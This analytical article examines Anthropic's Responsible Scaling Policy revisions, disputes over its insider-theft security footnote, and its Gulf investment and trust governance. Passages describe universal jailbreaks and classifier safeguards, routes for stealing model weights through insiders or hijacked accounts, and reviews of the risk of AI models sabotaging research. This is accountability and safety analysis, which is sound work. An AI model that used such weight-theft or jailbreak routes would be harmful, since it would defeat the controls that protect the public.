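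Lovely asked what a commitment means if the company can walk it back. The spokesperson denied to Obsolete that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose each change and the board must approve it, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That is a real hurdle, but nobody outside Anthropic's own governing bodies can block a change. (Version 2.2, also from May 2025, changed a footnote on security.)

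### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed the reasoning behind the whole policy. Anthropic argued that its old approach ignored a collective action problem, in which each party would accept restraint if all did but loses by restraining itself alone. If one careful company paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This had not happened yet, but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for.

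Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. For a model that could help a well-resourced team make weapons far deadlier than any past pandemic, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even such a team could not steal the model or get round its safeguards. That would probably require a security standard called RAND SL4. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that this standard is meant to stop hackers working for states and that the old policy had included it among Anthropic's own future commitments.

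Anthropic also dropped its general commitment to pause. It would still delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two cases. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay until it had made a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it had lost its lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor at that level could make such an argument and Anthropic had not yet matched their safeguards. It conceded that it would often lack the information to tell whether these conditions held. The case that worries people most is a close race against careless rivals, and these rules constrain Anthropic less in that case than when its rivals are far behind or careful.

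In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust more power than it had under version 2.0, when it only received such reports. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk.

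The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are "not hard commitments". It promises to grade its own progress in public and to try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to meet them.

Version 3.0 also changed the list of dangers. Williams and Freund note that it left out radiological and nuclear weapons and the monitoring of cyberattack abilities, without explanation, and added sabotage by AI systems. It also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, leaving a single threshold for AI research at the level of the old AI R&D-5. This ended a commitment to write a case explaining how the company had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

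The timing of that removal is awkward because Anthropic's models were getting close to triggering the requirement. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had reported that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have prompted the rewrite, since work on version 3.0 had started a year earlier.

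### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, led the rewrite. He had worked on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began arguing for the change the next month.

He thinks the old policy worked when its target was hard but achievable. It led Anthropic to make Claude much more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) involving biological and chemical weapons. This took effort from many teams with other priorities, and he believes it would not have happened without a published goal that the leadership supported.

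Karnofsky thought the policy's higher levels set goals that nobody could reach in time. They implied protection against state hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need it within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet that deadline except by stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. He thought that if Anthropic did this alone, it would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He did not rule out that a pause might be right one day, but he did not trust anyone to specify the conditions for it in advance.

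He also argued that the pause commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold might force the company to stop, so there was enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He didn't think the company had decided unreasonably, but he had felt the pressure. His admission deserves weight because he was close to these decisions and it reflects badly on Anthropic. It also bears out McCandlish's worry from 2023 about the temptation to go easy on the tests.

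Version 3.0 relieves the pressure by removing the consequence, although independent judges could have relieved some of that pressure with the consequence still in place. Karnofsky answered that suitable reviewers were scarce, partly because many candidates had friends at Anthropic or might hope for donations from its employees. He said the company was already trying to arrange regular reviews, although the policy did not yet require them.

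Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alert the world. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a long period in which a company can neither satisfy itself that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period would be asking others to act on evidence it found inconclusive.

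Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that a collective action problem had driven the change. Karnofsky instead put the old policy's design flaws first. He said he did not see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies near the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right about those companies, they are unlikely to adopt the recommendations voluntarily, however good an example Anthropic sets, and only regulation could make them do it. Karnofsky agrees that governments cannot leave this to the companies.

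### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but grew more positive as they studied it. They worry most that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny if it broke the commitment. A report that admits a high risk but justifies the release anyway will do neither. They also fear that other companies, 11 of which had adopted similar frameworks, will copy the removal of the commitment but not the new reports.

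In Anthropic's favor, they point out that it did not lower any existing protection. They value the Risk Reports because no other frontier company explains its decisions in such a structured way or covers internal models like this. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought it had lost less than others believed.

They compare three options for the company. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and later used the exception, but that would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, the option they prefer. Their case for honesty is persuasive, but version 3.0 does not remove the temptation they describe, because Anthropic can still justify a release by pointing to the risks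 from other companies' models. The board and the trust now have to approve that argument, which may help.

The complaint that the rules became weaker is correct about Anthropic's promises for future, more dangerous models. It is wrong about the safeguards on existing models, and it leaves out the transparency gained through some useful reports. Whether that gain makes up for the weaker promises depends on how likely Anthropic ever was to pause, because the loss is large only if it would have done so.

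Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of its Roadmap goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. Both were easy goals, and Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed targets. Version 3.2, released later that month, let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

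Version 3.4, in July, weakened a promise Anthropic had made in February to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could then object if the public version hid too much. Anthropic now has to show them to at least 200 employees. It announced this change plainly on its website and also began marking where it had cut material from the public reports.

### Disclosure, and whether the promises were binding

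Anthropic was most open about its biggest retreat, the end of the unilateral commitments. It explained the decision at the front of version 3.0, and Karnofsky defended it publicly at length. The complaint about poor announcements is much stronger for October 2024. The change log of version 2.0 did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise about finances or that it had broadened the exception for rivals. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published the same day, described the new policy as more flexible but said that "as before, we maintain our core commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A reader would have thought the core of the policy was unchanged.

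That sentence also matters for the complaint that Anthropic presented revisable rules as binding. In 2023 Anthropic had described its main ASL-3 commitments as "difficult, binding constraints" and told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Even in version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", although a footnote in that policy had made an exception based on what other developers did. Since Anthropic itself described the old commitments as unconditional, it is understandable that outsiders did too.

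Anthropic said from the start that it would probably change the rules, and version 1.0 included a procedure for doing so. But a reader could reasonably expect Anthropic to keep its promise to stop even if it adjusted its tests. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. Williams and Freund fault the company for failing to correct that impression.

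Karnofsky also says that the policy always warned that Anthropic might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is true of version 2.0 and of METR's original proposal for such policies, but it exaggerates the warning in version 1.0, which allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. People who judged Anthropic by its policy in the first year were relying on a firmer promise than he describes.

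## The May 2025 security change before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect. It changed one footnote, on which potential thieves of model weights the company had to guard against. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3 safeguards. The next day, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, accused the company of weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

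### What ASL-3 required

ASL-3 covers both misuse of a model and theft of its weights. To limit misuse, Anthropic had to make Opus 4 robust to persistent attempts to get help with weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), biosecurity experts had advised that a model would add to the danger mainly by helping someone over long periods and many exchanges. The company therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work reliably whatever the question. It trained separate language models, called classifiers, to read users' messages and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to hunt for jailbreaks. They and other testers found a few that might have worked, and the company said it had found effective fixes.

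To prevent theft, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attackers. The policy listed criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and employees among them. It left out states that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with similar resources. The company introduced more than 100 security controls. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expired. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. This helps because the weights are so large:

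time needed to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted transfer rate.

In a hypothetical example, transferring 2 terabytes out would take about half an hour at 1 gigabyte per second, but 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, which gives defenders time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to reach low enough rates only over time. 5.2% of its staff worked on security and related jobs, just inside the 5–10% it had anticipated in its policy.

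### Precaution or requirement

Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these safeguards. After releasing its previous top model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2, the company decided to apply stronger safeguards to the next one whether or not it had shown they were necessary, because it wanted to be ready and expected to need practice. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic kept studying whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if not.

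Anthropic's policy made ASL-3 compulsory unless the company could rule out the need for it, and Anthropic admitted that it could not. The launch announcement made ASL-3 sound optional by noting that the policy allowed Anthropic to err on the side of caution. Because ASL-3 was compulsory, the exact wording of its security standard mattered.

### The new footnote

The policy still listed employees among the possible thieves, and the footnote specified which ones. In the 31 March version, Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In version 2.2, it promised to deal with "basic" insiders and excluded "sophisticated" ones, defining both words by a person's access rather than skill.

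| Insider | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process model weights and cannot request it | Covered by the promise on "most insider risk" | Covered |
| Has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access | Covered by the promise on "most insider risk" | Excluded |
| Compromised by a state | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

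The definitions overlap, so an employee who has no access today but can ask for it is a basic insider by one and a sophisticated insider by the other. This could be common, since Anthropic granted access to the weights on request and for limited periods.

The excluded employees still faced safeguards. The second person's approval and the limits on outgoing data applied to them more than to anyone else, and Anthropic said at the launch that it would keep improving its protection against sophisticated insiders. But the company no longer had to show that these measures would stop the excluded employees. Anthropic described the change on its website as "a minor revision" and gave its reasons in the policy's change log.

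### Greenblatt's criticism

Greenblatt doubted that the revision was minor, because nobody outside the company knew how many people it exempted. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. He guessed that the exemption might cover anyone who could work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, possibly a large share of the technical staff.

If so, he argued, the change also weakened protection against outsiders. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. A company that cannot stop its own engineers from stealing a model may not be able to stop a gang that has hijacked one of them, although the policy still promised protection against the gang. The number of people with access therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that each of them has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an account. The chance that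 at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is about 5% for 50 people and 63% for 1,000. The need for a second person's approval makes a hijacked account less useful, but outsiders cannot tell how much less without details that Anthropic has good reason to keep secret.

Greenblatt also thought the change made it harder for staff to hold the company to its rules. Employees who know something about security can check whether the company is complying by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights. If the rule does not cover theft by those employees, the fact that they could steal the weights easily no longer means the company is breaking it.

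His most serious suspicion, based on the timing, was that Anthropic had been out of compliance for some time before 14 May. The company needed ASL-3 security as soon as it could not rule out that Opus 4 required it. He asked why Anthropic would change the wording just before the launch if the security it had ready already met the old wording.

Greenblatt acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to maintain. It might have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the rule changed. It might also have made its decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May, though he hoped it had not left such a decision until the last eight days before the launch. The policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network.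 Anthropic did not date its decision in its launch report or state in the change log whether it had met the old wording until the change. Greenblatt's suspicion is reasonable, but the public evidence cannot confirm it.

He did not think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal in itself. He credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining changes to its policy, and wrote that other companies had made weaker security commitments and mostly had worse safety policies. In his view, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the threshold, and had much weaker safeguards. But it bothered him that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for its compliance, which he thought would be unacceptable once models became far more dangerous.

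### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave one reason for weapons and another for AI research.

The ASL-3 weapons threshold concerns people with basic scientific training. Anthropic argued that the danger was large numbers of them getting an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. In its view, the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. This argument is fairly convincing for a model like Opus 4, because an employee who stole it would probably want money or an advantage for a competitor and would have little reason to give it to would-be terrorists.

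But the argument is mostly about how likely a theft is, with little about how bad one would be. Anthropic expected to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks, but it could not recall stolen weights. It warned in its launch report that a thief could run the model elsewhere without monitoring or safeguards. Greenblatt added that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and that it could then spread widely. He still thought the lower standard was defensible for this threshold.

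Anthropic's reason is much weaker for AI research. The relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic argued that the danger was that a model with this ability would commit sabotage inside the company, which generally did not depend on theft. This ignores that, as Greenblatt pointed out, a less careful developer could use a stolen copy to speed up AI research considerably.

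The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of version 2.2, which required the ASL-3 Security Standard at this threshold. That standard is meant to prevent theft, so there was little point in requiring it if theft hardly mattered for a model that could automate research. Anthropic would also have relied on ASL-3 security until a model could dramatically accelerate AI development, when a stricter standard would apply. It later took the threat from insiders more seriously, at least in its advice to others. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the company's 2026 recommendations to the industry called for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Opus 4 had not reached the research threshold, so this flaw mattered more for later models than for the launch.

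Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept the exclusion but justified it differently. The company wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In May 2025 it had instead called protection against these insiders unwarranted. Both explanations can be true, since a company is unlikely to pay for protection it considers unnecessary. But the later one makes it more plausible that Anthropic would have struggled to meet the old wording in May 2025, as Greenblatt suspected.

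### Spies at the cloud companies

Amazon and Google run Claude in their own data centres, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would too. Oliver Habryka, who had exposed Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements the year before, argued on LessWrong that this arrangement probably breached Anthropic's policy, which promised to protect Claude's weights from corporate espionage teams. He reasoned that a team backed by a senior executive at one of these companies could get physical access to machines that held the weights, and that a competent team could probably copy them.

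Habryka put the chance at about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. One critic thought that far too high, since an attempt would be a serious crime that could permanently damage the company responsible. Habryka said he cared less about Anthropic's security than about whether the RSP meant anything.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment and that the company had made no exceptions. He also told Habryka that the May footnote addressed his concern. Holden Karnofsky agreed that the threat was out of scope, because he took "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, citing a definition from the American government's cybersecurity agency. At this level of capability, he was mainly worried about terrorists, and he doubted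 that the cloud companies had teams dedicated to stealing from their partners. Another defender pointed out that Amazon had designed its servers so that none of its staff could reach customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to a machine had often found ways round such protections.

Habryka has the better argument about what the policy means. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", while the list includes corporate spies as a separate item and partners' systems have a separate rule. Karnofsky wrote that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights. He added that even after asking around, he did not know why the footnote referred to access to systems. Habryka had expected the exemption to cover 50 to 100 people, and thought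 Karnofsky's reading might cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access.

If the footnote exempts everyone with access to the machines, Anthropic probably kept its promise, but the promise offers little protection against people at the cloud companies. If it exempts only people with authorised access to the weights, Anthropic still promised to guard against most of the cloud companies' staff. Whether it kept that promise depends on technical protections that outsiders cannot inspect. Habryka therefore showed that the policy was unclear but did not prove that Anthropic broke it. Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic repeated the definition based on access to systems and still listed corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers.

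### Who checked

Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who were responsible for launching Opus 4, also decided whether Anthropic's safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need their approval. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow either man's judgement of what it meant.

Anthropic added costly safeguards despite the threat of a missed launch, and its policy probably helped to get them built. But the policy did not stop the company from narrowing a requirement just before having to meet it. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But he argued that they should need much stronger reasons than they now do, especially when they change a rule in response to a pending event.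 The footnote was such a change, though the reason for it was fairly good as it applied to weapons.

A company can also misjudge its own compliance without changing any rule. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap was still open in February, when the company published a report rating the risk from its models as very low. It later changed that rating to low. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but said that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, but readers of the February report had no way to find it.

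Before Opus 4 launched, outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's initial design for its ASL-3 security and suggested important improvements. The company also holds several general security certifications. Anthropic's policy also promises a yearly outside review, but it covers only whether the company follows the policy's main procedures, not whether the safeguards work.

METR has gone further, using material that Anthropic did not publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised draft. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk that Anthropic's models would automate research. These reviews test the company's reasoning about what its models might do, but do not establish whether its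 security met the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its new power to request an outside review of the August Risk Report, and thezvi urged it to do so next time.

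## Gulf investment and who controls the company

Anthropic's security rules deal with people who might steal its models, but an investor can gain influence over the company by owning part of it or by supplying money it would struggle to find elsewhere. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, two monarchies whose people cannot vote out their rulers. Nine months earlier he had written that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI entered the world.

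Critics accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of hypocrisy. They also worried that Gulf governments might use their money to change what the company did. Anthropic's main protection against investor pressure was the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which had not yet chosen most of the board.

### The FTX shares

A Gulf state became a part-owner of Anthropic before the company sought investment from the region. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had owned nearly 8% of Anthropic. When its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The biggest buyer paid about $500 million and was owned by Mubadala, a state investment fund in Abu Dhabi, part of the UAE.

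The money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic gained nothing by tolerating this buyer. But the company had shown that it could keep a government out, and it did not do so with Abu Dhabi. The UAE, like Saudi Arabia, is not a democracy, so the lack of democracy cannot have been Anthropic's only objection to the Saudis. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gives the UAE 18 points out of 100, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*.

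### Amodei's memo to staff

By the summer of 2025 Anthropic wanted investment from the Gulf. Amodei explained why in a message to employees, which WIRED obtained. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and thought that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to it. His argument depends on the company's founding premise, that a safety-first company can do good only by building frontier models. If that is true, and those models cost more every year, the company has a strong reason to take money from almost anyone. A reader who doubts the premise would see the need for capital as an ordinary commercial motive.

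Amodei proposed accepting passive investment, in which a fund buys shares and waits for them to rise, but he still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf. He feared that authoritarian governments could use control over AI chips and the buildings that house them to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

The distinction between owning shares in Anthropic and hosting its data centre is sound, though limited. In a dispute, a shareholder can sell the shares or complain, but a host government controls the police, the electricity and the land. It could cut off the computing power or send people in to copy the model weights, and Anthropic's security staff could do little to stop it.

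The memo is useful evidence because Amodei wrote it for colleagues and admitted things he would have left out of a press release. He acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators", and added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also conceded that investors might gain "some soft power", because Anthropic would hope to raise money from them again in later rounds and would find it harder to refuse them favours. He worried that the largest sums might require concessions on matters such as data centres. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making any, and to "hold firm" if investors asked.

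He expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a "Comms Headache" caused by commentators who did not understand the substance. He saw no inconsistency in a company asking the government to forbid something for everyone, then reluctantly doing it too if the government refused and competitors went ahead.

### Is that consistent?

As a matter of logic, Amodei is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five AI companies compete, and each one that takes Gulf money does 4 units of harm by making autocrats richer and more influential. A company falls behind if it refuses the money while the others accept it. If Anthropic is as good for the world as it believes, its falling behind does 6 units of harm. Under a ban, nobody takes the money and nobody falls behind, so there is no harm. Without a ban, the other four take the money regardless of what Anthropic does, and Anthropic adds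 4 units of harm by accepting or 6 by refusing. It should therefore campaign for a ban and, without having to change its mind about anything, take the money if the campaign fails.

The example works only because 6 is more than 4. If refusing did 3 units of harm, Anthropic should refuse even if every rival accepted. In general, a company with these aims should take the money only if

harm from falling behind > harm from taking the money.

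The failure of a ban can increase the benefit of accepting Gulf money, but it does not automatically reduce the harm, even if rivals accept it too. Nobody can measure the benefit or the harm, and Amodei's company benefits if he overestimates the former or underestimates the latter. His argument shows that accepting the money could be consistent with his principles, but whether Anthropic ought to accept it depends on those two estimates.

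The argument also has no natural stopping point, since it could justify a data centre in Abu Dhabi if enough rivals built them there. Amodei stopped short of that even though OpenAI had announced one, so he evidently thought that some things were too harmful to copy. That counts in his favour, but he gave no general rule for telling which things they are. (Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.)

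Anthropic had campaigned against sending advanced chips to authoritarian countries and against building huge training centres there, but it had not publicly asked the American government to stop AI companies selling shares to Gulf funds. It was therefore not doing what it had wanted to ban, which makes the charge of hypocrisy weaker than Amodei himself seems to have assumed. But it also means he could not excuse the investments by pointing to the failure of the ban he had in mind, unless he saw investment and data centres as part of the same unhealthy closeness to the Gulf.

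The memo is harder to reconcile with *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, which called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". Amodei wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI, partly for their own defence and partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. A coalition of democracies would control the supply chain and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for supporting its aims. Selling shares to Abu Dhabi is compatible with defending democracies, because the money helps an American company and the chips stay out of the Gulf, but it does nothing to prevent abuses in authoritarian countries. It also lets an autocracy share in the benefits by investing, whereas the essay's plan would have required it to support the coalition's aims.

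Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024. If a Saudi shareholding threatened national security then, OpenAI's success in finding Gulf backers did not reduce the threat. Anthropic may have seen a real difference between Saudi Arabia and its neighbours, and the memo named only the UAE and Qatar as possible sources of investment, but the company has not publicly explained the difference.

### What the Gulf funds bought

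Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, invested first. On 2 September 2025, six weeks after the memo, QIA (2025) announced that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion round (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic raised another $30 billion in February 2026. TechBriefly (2026) listed MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi firm that invests in AI, among that round's co-leaders and QIA among the other investors. MGX also joined the $65 billion round in May 2026, and so did QIA, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reported that MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public that November.

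The last column of the table shows the small share of the company that $1 billion bought, calculated by dividing $1 billion by the company's total value.

| Date | Amount raised | Value of the company | Gulf state investors | Share that $1 billion bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar's fund | 0.55% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, Qatar's fund | 0.26% |
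| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, Qatar's fund | 0.10% |
| November 2026 (stock market listing) | Nearly $120 billion | About $1.1 trillion, counting only shares already issued | MGX | 0.09% |

Neither fund's total holding is public, but a minimum can be estimated for MGX. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX's stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November. The stake must be worth more than the gain, so MGX owned at least $20 billion ÷ $97.17 = 206 million shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's holding at 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the stock, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares. MGX's minimum is therefore about 1.5% of the company. If it paid half the closing price on average, it would own twice as many shares, or about 3%.

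The Intercept judged that MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited, partly because MGX had bought in late. Varghese reports that MGX already owned some shares before the February round, but even a 3% stake is far from control. *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (Rahman, 2026) also lists Damac, a private property company in Dubai, among Anthropic's early backers.

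Amodei's first downside, that autocrats would profit, has proved large. MGX has gained $20 billion, though it can use the money only by selling shares or borrowing against them. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, runs the UAE's national security and intelligence services. Journalists and researchers have linked him to the hacking of dissidents' phones. He also chairs G42, an Emirati AI company that helped found MGX. Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tied G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for surveillance.

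The Intercept also found signs that G42 and MGX had set up their computer systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. This is weak evidence of anything improper. It suggests that the two firms are ordinary customers, who have no special access to the model weights.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Emirati stake made Anthropic's case against authoritarian governments look more like a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy. The stake alone doesn't prove insincerity, because a company can sincerely want to keep advanced chips from China and still take Abu Dhabi's money for the reasons Amodei gave. Tokson's criticism is stronger when applied to Anthropic's public language. In a policy paper from May 2026, the company described a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments in general, but its examples were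 Chinese and it did not mention that one of its owners was an authoritarian government. Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept, though Amodei, its chief executive, had already written a frank defence for his staff.

### How a small shareholder can matter

An investor with 0.1% of the votes will almost never decide the outcome. But Amodei was right to worry about later rounds, since an investor can also pressure a company by threatening not to invest again.

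The May 2026 round shows how this could work. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, so the new investors received 6.7% of the company (65 ÷ 965). Suppose some of them had pulled out at the last minute, and Anthropic had needed to cut its price by 5% to replace them. Its valuation before the new money would have fallen from $900 billion to $855 billion, and the same $65 billion would have bought 7.1% of the company (65 ÷ (855 + 65)). Anthropic's existing owners would have given up an extra 0.3 percentage points, worth about $3 billion. The funds that pulled out could have imposed this cost whether they already owned 3% of Anthropic or none of it.

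A company is under more pressure from investors when it needs more money and fewer others are willing to supply it. The pressure is greatest, and hardest to resist, when the company is about to run short. An investor would not have to make a threat then, because managers who hope for more money may avoid saying things that would annoy the investor.

Anthropic has made no visible concessions to its Gulf investors. The Intercept's article, though hostile, reported none on data centres or chips. In a May 2026 paper, the company still called for limits on chip exports to China, but those limits did not harm Abu Dhabi's interests. The paper does not mention the UAE, which is consistent with Emirati soft power but also with a focus on China.

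Anthropic now depends much less on any one fund than it did in July 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed to go public. The listing and a private share sale alongside it brought in about $117 billion more after costs. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it, but Anthropic could clearly have managed without MGX that week. This doesn't prove that Amodei was wrong to want Gulf money 16 months earlier, when nobody knew how much others would pay.

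Anthropic will probably need still more investment. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September 2026. Its cash is more than three times the amount due that year but only about a quarter of the total. Anthropic expects to pay much of the rest from sales, and if sales fall short it will have to go back to investors.

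Anthropic's suppliers have more power over it than the Gulf funds do. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic rent that equipment. These contracts set out when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay. A revenue target matters for safety because a company that must meet it to receive its next payment has a reason not to delay a model. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The allegation that Amazon shaped Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 also remains an inference.

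### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) was supposed to keep investors from having final control of the company. Its trustees act mainly by using their special stock, Class T, to elect and remove directors.

That is nearly all of the trustees' formal power. Class T carries no vote on the other matters stockholders decide. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's registration statement for the listing denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can also advise the board and the company's leaders, a role Anthropic described when it appointed the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee. And they receive advance notice of a few important steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure*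 (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, presumes that the notice is meant to let the trust's directors try to prevent such a step.

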